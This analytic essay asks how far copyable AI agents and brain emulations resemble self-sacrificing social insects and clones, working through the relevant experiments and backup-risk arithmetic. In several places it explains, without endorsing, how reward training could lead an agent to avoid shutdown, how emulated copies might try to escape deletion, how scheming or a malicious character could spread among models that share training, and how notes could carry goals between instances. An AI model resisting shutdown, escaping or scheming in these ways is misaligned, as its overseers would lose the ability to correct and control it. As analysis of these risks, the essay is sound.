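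## How far copyable agents resemble these organisms

A worker ant that dies defending the nest saves relatives who share some of her genes, and a running program could similarly end for the sake of copies that share all of its code. Carl Shulman used this parallel to predict how copied minds would behave under competition. Jan Kulveit used Pando, the aspen clone, to ask what counts as one individual in an AI system.

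### Shulman's argument about copied minds

A whole brain emulation would be a program that reproduces a human brain closely enough to do the same work. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition among emulations would favour superorganisms, by which he means groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

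People work much better at some times than at others, so an employer could save an emulation's state at its best, start a copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Suppose an emulation averages 4 units of work an hour over a day that includes tiredness and sleep, but manages 12 in its best hour. Repeating that hour with fresh copies would triple the output of the same computers. For a longer job, the employer could save and copy the emulation after it had learned what the job required.

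Deletion would also make experiments easier. An employer could teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. Deletion would help with loyalty too, since the employer could test one saved version thoroughly and replace each working copy with a fresh copy of it before experience changed the working copy's values.

Copies that cared about their own survival would try to escape, but Shulman thinks several beliefs could make others accept deletion. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. A copy with that view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for a country. Even an emulation that cared only about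 its own future copies would want those copies to care about one another.

The last step in the argument is that competition would favor lineages that accept deletion. If copying is cheap, owners will keep making copies until an emulation's wages only just cover the rent of its computer. Suppose the rent is 10 a day and a self-concerned emulation earns 10. A lineage that accepts deletion and earns 12 on the same computer can bid the rent up to 11, which the self-concerned emulation cannot pay. Shulman concludes that such superorganisms would come to dominate an unregulated market. A government could forbid them, but a country that allowed them might outgrow countries that did not.

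The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are harder to maintain and less necessary than Shulman supposes. Values are more unified within a brain than within a family, and within a firm than within a nation. Values may also be hard to separate from the rest of a large mind. If copies adapt to different circumstances, their values may drift apart, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources.

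Their skills would also diverge. Suppose one copy becomes a lawyer who can produce 10 units of legal work or 2 of medical work, and another becomes a doctor who can produce 10 units of medical work or 2 of legal work. If nobody can merge the two minds, an employer who insists on a single version may have to use a generalist who can produce 6 units of either. Two generalists would then produce 12 units in total, compared with 20 from the two specialists.

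Hanson adds that contracts and property rights could secure most of the gains. An emulation could agree before copying that each copy will end when it can no longer pay for its computer. He accepts that workers copied from one highly trained emulation could coordinate somewhat more easily, but sees no reason why this would lead to much more coordination on larger scales.

Hanson's reply is persuasive about very large groups. It is a weaker objection to the prediction about deletion, because his contracts also work more smoothly with copies that end peacefully, and he expects some selection for such copies.

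### What counts as one individual

Kulveit argued in 2025 that AI systems are at least as hard to divide into individuals as Pando, whose separate stems share roots. He thinks people who picture an AI as a single human-like self may overestimate how stable its goals are in any one conversation and overlook cooperation among many instances with the same training.

Most current AI systems of this kind are language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and many conversations can then use the same weights at once. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare candidates for what the individual is, assuming there are minds, or something like them, to count.

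| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty | Does it end when one conversation ends for good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights and the structure that uses them | Behaves very differently in different contexts | No |
| Physical instance | Hardware running the model | One conversation can use many machines, and one machine can serve many conversations | No |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | A conversation that switches models would contain several individuals | Yes |
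| Thread | A conversation that continues across changes of model | The individual is spread over different models | Yes |
| Model-persona | A character that one model adopts in many conversations | Characters may not be distinct and stable enough inside the model | No |

Beckmann and Butlin think the strongest candidates are the virtual instance, the model-persona, and a character within a single virtual instance. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers the thread. Jonathan Birch rejects any individual that lasts through a conversation, because he thinks too little connects one step of the computation to the next.

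Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, starts from the observation that users recognise the manner of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, in text they have never seen. Loi has not tested this, but argues that if people could do it reliably in blind tests with the familiar catchphrases removed, the best explanation might be a real pattern of dispositions. However, the same character could in principle appear in different systems, and one system could persist while its character changed.

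Whether an instance is expendable therefore depends on which lineage we mean. If a company replaces a model's weights but keeps its character, the lineage ends if we define it by weights but continues if we define it by character. Biologists face a milder version of this choice when they decide whether to count genets or ramets.

### Software that evolved sterility and sacrifice

Some software evolves by something close to natural selection. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis*, Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) filled a simulated world with 400 organisms, each of which could grow to 25 cells. Every cell was a small program that could copy itself and earn resources by carrying out logical operations. When an organism had collected 500 units of resources, one of its cells, chosen at random, founded a new organism that replaced another. A cell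 could also run an instruction that made it and its descendants sterile, so that none of them could be chosen to found a new organism.

Eight of the nine operations damaged the cell that performed them. Each time, every instruction in its program had a small chance of changing at random. The researchers varied this chance and ran 30 populations at each level. With no damage, sterile cells stayed rare. When the chance was 0.00075 per instruction, an average of 71.6% of cells became sterile, and these cells did 99% of the damaging work.

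A sterile cell performed about 64 damaging operations on average, and a fertile cell performed 0.6. At those averages, any given instruction has nearly a 5% chance of having changed in a sterile cell and about a 0.04% chance in a fertile one. When damage was ten or a hundred times as likely, fewer cells became sterile, because the damaging work destroyed the programs that performed it.

Before any cells became sterile, some fertile cells had already taken on most of the damaging work. In another experiment, the researchers applied each bout of damage to whichever fertile cell had the least damage, so that specialisation could no longer keep any of them undamaged. Only 6.4% of cells then became sterile. Losing sterile cells did little harm because the fertile ones kept undamaged copies of the program, and a saved copy gives a software agent similar protection.

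Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots that earned rewards by pushing food to a white wall. A robot could keep the reward or give it up, and the other seven would then share a reward of a different size. Each robot's 33 genes set the connections in the network that controlled its movements and its choice.

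The researchers controlled relatedness by cloning. For example, a group with seven copies of one robot and one unrelated robot had an average relatedness of 0.75. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and ran 20 populations of 200 groups for 500 generations under each combination.

Hamilton's rule predicts that sharing will spread when $r$ is greater than $c/b$. If keeping an item is worth 1 and sharing it is worth 2 in total to the others, $r$ must be above 0.5. Sharing evolved in every combination of $r$ and $c/b$ that met this condition. When $r$ equalled $c/b$, robots shared about half of their items and the populations differed widely, as expected if sharing brought no net gain or loss. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, paired robots similarly evolved to help clones often and strangers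 very little.

*Suicidal selection* (Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria, 2019) reports an experiment that comes closer to fatal defence. Its digital organisms could attempt an instruction that had a 5% chance of killing them. An organism's metabolic rate determined how much computing time its line got, and in one version a death multiplied the rate of nearby relatives by five. After about 2,000 generations, 12.5% of organisms attempted the instruction, compared with 0.09% when a death helped nobody. When a death slowed nearby strangers instead, 7.1% did.

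None of these experiments measured feeling. The robots evolved to give up rewards, but they had no pain signal that selection could weaken, so we can't infer from their behavior whether a self-sacrificing agent would suffer less.

### Relatedness between copies

Two instances of one model have identical weights. If those weights compete with other lineages of weights, the two instances have a relatedness of 1, as clone-mates do. But relatedness measures similarity above the population average, so if every agent in a market ran the same weights, helping another copy could not make those weights any more common.

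Training can also make agents' shared interests independent of their similarity. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* distinguishes agents that have the same weights from agents that share a context, a memory, a reward or a role in training. If training rewards only the winner of a debate between two copies of a model, it pushes them to compete even though they are clones. Two unrelated models from different companies could instead take turns in a conversation and receive one joint reward, which would push them to cooperate.

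An experiment on language models shows that cooperation between copies can be unreliable. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play a 20-round game. In each round, each player received 10 points and could put any number of them into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. They first paired different models and told each one either that it was playing another AI or, falsely, that it was playing itself.

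Falsely telling models that they were playing against themselves changed their average contributions by up to about four points. With one exception, models instructed to put the group first gave less after this message, and models instructed to maximise their own points gave more. The effects were smaller when the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped repeating who the opponent was.

Long and Teplica then had four real copies of a model play together. For each point a player contributed, it got back 0.4 and the other three got 1.2 in total, so the contributor lost 0.6 overall. If the points had been offspring, clones should have contributed everything. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 instructed to put the group first contributed up to 2.5 points more when told they were playing copies. But copies of Llama 4 with neutral instructions were contributing almost nothing by the end, whether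 or not they were told.

The result shows that identical weights were not enough to make these models treat one another's gains as their own. It does not contradict Hamilton's rule, because the points had no effect on which model anyone copied. The models date from 2025, and models with different training might behave differently.

### Replacement and lost learning

A new instance of a program can start almost at once, unlike a new honeybee, so in the formula $L = c + g + k$, both $c$, the term for rearing a successor, and $g$, the term for missed work, can be small. The remaining term is $k$, the value of what the lost unit had learned. In harvester ants, by contrast, missed work seemed to be the largest term.

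A language model with fixed weights keeps what it learns during a job in its context (the text it is working from) and in any notes it has saved. It also carries internal results forward from each token. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the largest systems, predicting the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens. Running the same weights over a saved transcript can rebuild these results, apart from small differences between runs. An emulation's experience would change its simulated brain, so its operator would have to save that brain's whole state.

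Several instances can also read the same notes, much as several honeybees can follow the same dance, but notes can preserve much more detail. Notes may still be a poor substitute for merging what two specialised copies have learned.

The formula for $L$ leaves out the harm an instance does to its lineage by making a mistake. Suppose we count the loss of one instance as 1 unit and the loss of its whole lineage as a million. If an instance deletes a customer's files, and this creates a 1 in 10,000 chance that the company withdraws the model, the expected loss is 100 units. An agent that is easy to replace can therefore still need to be very careful about how it affects people.

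### Shared faults

Copies of a program tend to fail for the same reasons. If a malformed file crashes one instance, it will probably crash every other instance that opens it, and a fresh copy will have the same fault. This danger is more like disease in a clone than disease in a honeybee colony, whose members differ genetically. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* says that problems such as scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers do not want, are more likely to occur together in models with a shared training history.

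Shared risks harm a lineage's long-run growth more than independent ones, so replaceable copies still have reason to avoid dangers they would all face together. Suppose a thousand copies must each decide whether to run a command with a 1% chance of being destructive. If the copies reason alike, they will probably all run it or all refuse. If they all run it, there is a 1% chance of losing all thousand, whereas independent risks would lead to the loss of about ten.

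Software has an advantage over clones and colonies because a developer who finds a fault can remove it from every copy with an update.

### Copies that diverge

Copies can also start to work against one another. Goldsby and colleagues tested this by disabling the sterility instruction in some cells, which could then found new organisms despite their damage. These defectors became more common at first but later died out, because the organisms they founded passed on more damage. Each organism grew from a single cell through few cell divisions, so defectors had little opportunity to spread inside it.

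Restarting every instance from one saved state, as Shulman proposed, would have a similar effect. Any goals an instance had acquired during its week of work would be lost at the restart. This protection would be weaker if instances could affect the next saved state, for example by writing notes that all later instances read. A note that led each instance to preserve it could spread even if it made their work worse.

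Copies can diverge without any change in their weights. Beckmann and Butlin cite research in which certain prompts radically changed a model's behaviour. In some experiments, further training on the narrow task of writing insecure code also gave a model a broadly malicious character. Two instances that began with the same weights may therefore end up with conflicting aims.

Kulveit suggests that systems with similar training might instead cooperate without communicating, because each predicts that the others will act as it does and treats this as a reason to act the same way. Identical weights guarantee neither outcome, so developers would have to test for both.

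### Selection, training and design

The argument about pain assumes that the strength of bad feelings evolved to match the harm that injuries did. Software agents could come to behave like expendable units without any such history.

Selection acts on software when customers or companies keep some models and abandon others. Shulman's market works this way, and it could favour lineages that accept deletion. But selection needs differences that the next version inherits. Waibel and colleagues likewise conclude that their result extends to synthetic organisms with heritable properties. If every instance starts from the same fixed weights and leaves nothing behind, ending one instance rather than another cannot change what later instances are like.

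Training selects behaviour by the reward it earns rather than the offspring it produces. Suppose an agent in training earns 1 point per step for up to ten steps. If its operator shuts it down after four, it earns 4 points instead of 10, so training will favour avoiding shutdown whenever the agent can, even though the weights survive and the lineage may have lost nothing. If the designer instead gives the full 10 points to an agent that stops when told to, training will favour stopping. The instance is equally expendable under both reward schemes, so its expendability does not determine which behaviour it learns.

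Developers can also choose an agent's character more directly. Beckmann and Butlin describe how Anthropic trains Claude using a written constitution that sets out a character and values. A developer could make an agent timid or bold in this way, regardless of how serious its loss would be.

### Before and after a backup

Suppose an instance has done 100 hours of work in a week and backed up none of it. It is considering an untested software update that would save 2 hours but might crash it permanently. Starting a new copy uses the equivalent of 0.1 hours of work, and 0.4 hours of work go undone while it gets ready.

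| Hours lost in a crash | After a week of unsaved work | Just after a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a new copy ($c$) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Work missed meanwhile ($g$) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Unsaved work and learning ($k$) | 100 | 0 |
| Total ($L$) | 100.5 | 0.5 |

The update saves time only if the instance survives, so the highest acceptable risk of a crash is $b/(L+b)$, where $b$ is the 2 hours the update saves and $L$ is the number of hours lost in a crash. That limit is about 2% before the backup and 80% after it. If the risk is 5%, updating before the backup loses about 3 hours on average, while updating after it gains about 1.9 hours.

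If a backup takes 0.1 hours, the best plan is to back up before installing the update, which gains about 1.8 hours on average. An ant cannot save a copy of what she has learned before leaving the nest. The calculation assumes that the update cannot damage the backup and that the backup does not already contain a fault that would crash it again.

Backups take time, so an agent should not make them constantly. If each takes $s$ hours and crashes occur every $m$ hours on average, saving every $T$ hours costs about

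$$\frac{s}{T} + \frac{T}{2m}$$

for each hour worked. The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost, since a crash destroys half an interval's work on average. The total is lowest when $T = \sqrt{2sm}$. With $s$ at 0.1 and $m$ at 500, the agent should save every 10 hours, which costs it 2% of its time. Saving every hour, or only every 100 hours, would cost about 10%.

### Caution, defence and suffering

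An agent that serves its lineage well should therefore become more cautious as unsaved work accumulates, and bolder after each backup. Ant and bee workers, by contrast, tend to move to more dangerous jobs as they age and have less work left to give. The prediction applies only if selection, training or design has made the agent respond to what its lineage would lose, and if the agent knows when its last backup was.

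The prediction about self-sacrifice also applies to copyable agents under similar conditions. Suppose malicious software has infected the computer an instance is using, and the instance can stop it from spreading only by shutting the computer down and ending itself. If the infection would lose the other copies 1,000 hours of work, shutting down is worthwhile when the chance of spread is above about 10% before the backup, or 0.05% after it. This resembles a sick *Temnothorax* ant leaving her nest. An agent whose training rewarded only its own results might keep running anyway.

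Copies in a large group should also be more restrained in responding to intruders, as honeybees are when more nestmates are present. If one copy can block an intruder, the lineage gains nothing when a thousand others leave their work to help.

None of this implies that copyable agents would suffer less, and Shulman's emulations are the clearest example. An accurate emulation of a human brain would reproduce the mechanisms of human pain, which evolved in people who could die only once. If the emulation were conscious, it might accept deletion because of its beliefs about copies and still feel a burn as intensely as the original person did. Later editing or selection might reduce its pain, but we could not infer that from its willingness to be deleted.

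The backup example leads to the same conclusion for other kinds of agent. Saving a copy to another computer reduces the lineage's potential loss from about 100 hours to half an hour, but it need not change anything inside the running instance. If damage would have made that instance suffer just before the backup, the same damage would presumably make it suffer just afterwards. Knowing about the backup might make the instance less afraid of a crash by changing what it expects, but damage could still hurt just as much.

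Selection over many generations could in principle produce agents that respond less to damage. The scaling problem would remain, because an agent may instead take more risks because rewards attract it more strongly. A developer could make an agent equally bold by changing a reward or a line in a written constitution, and its willingness to take risks would not show which change had occurred or whether it felt anything.
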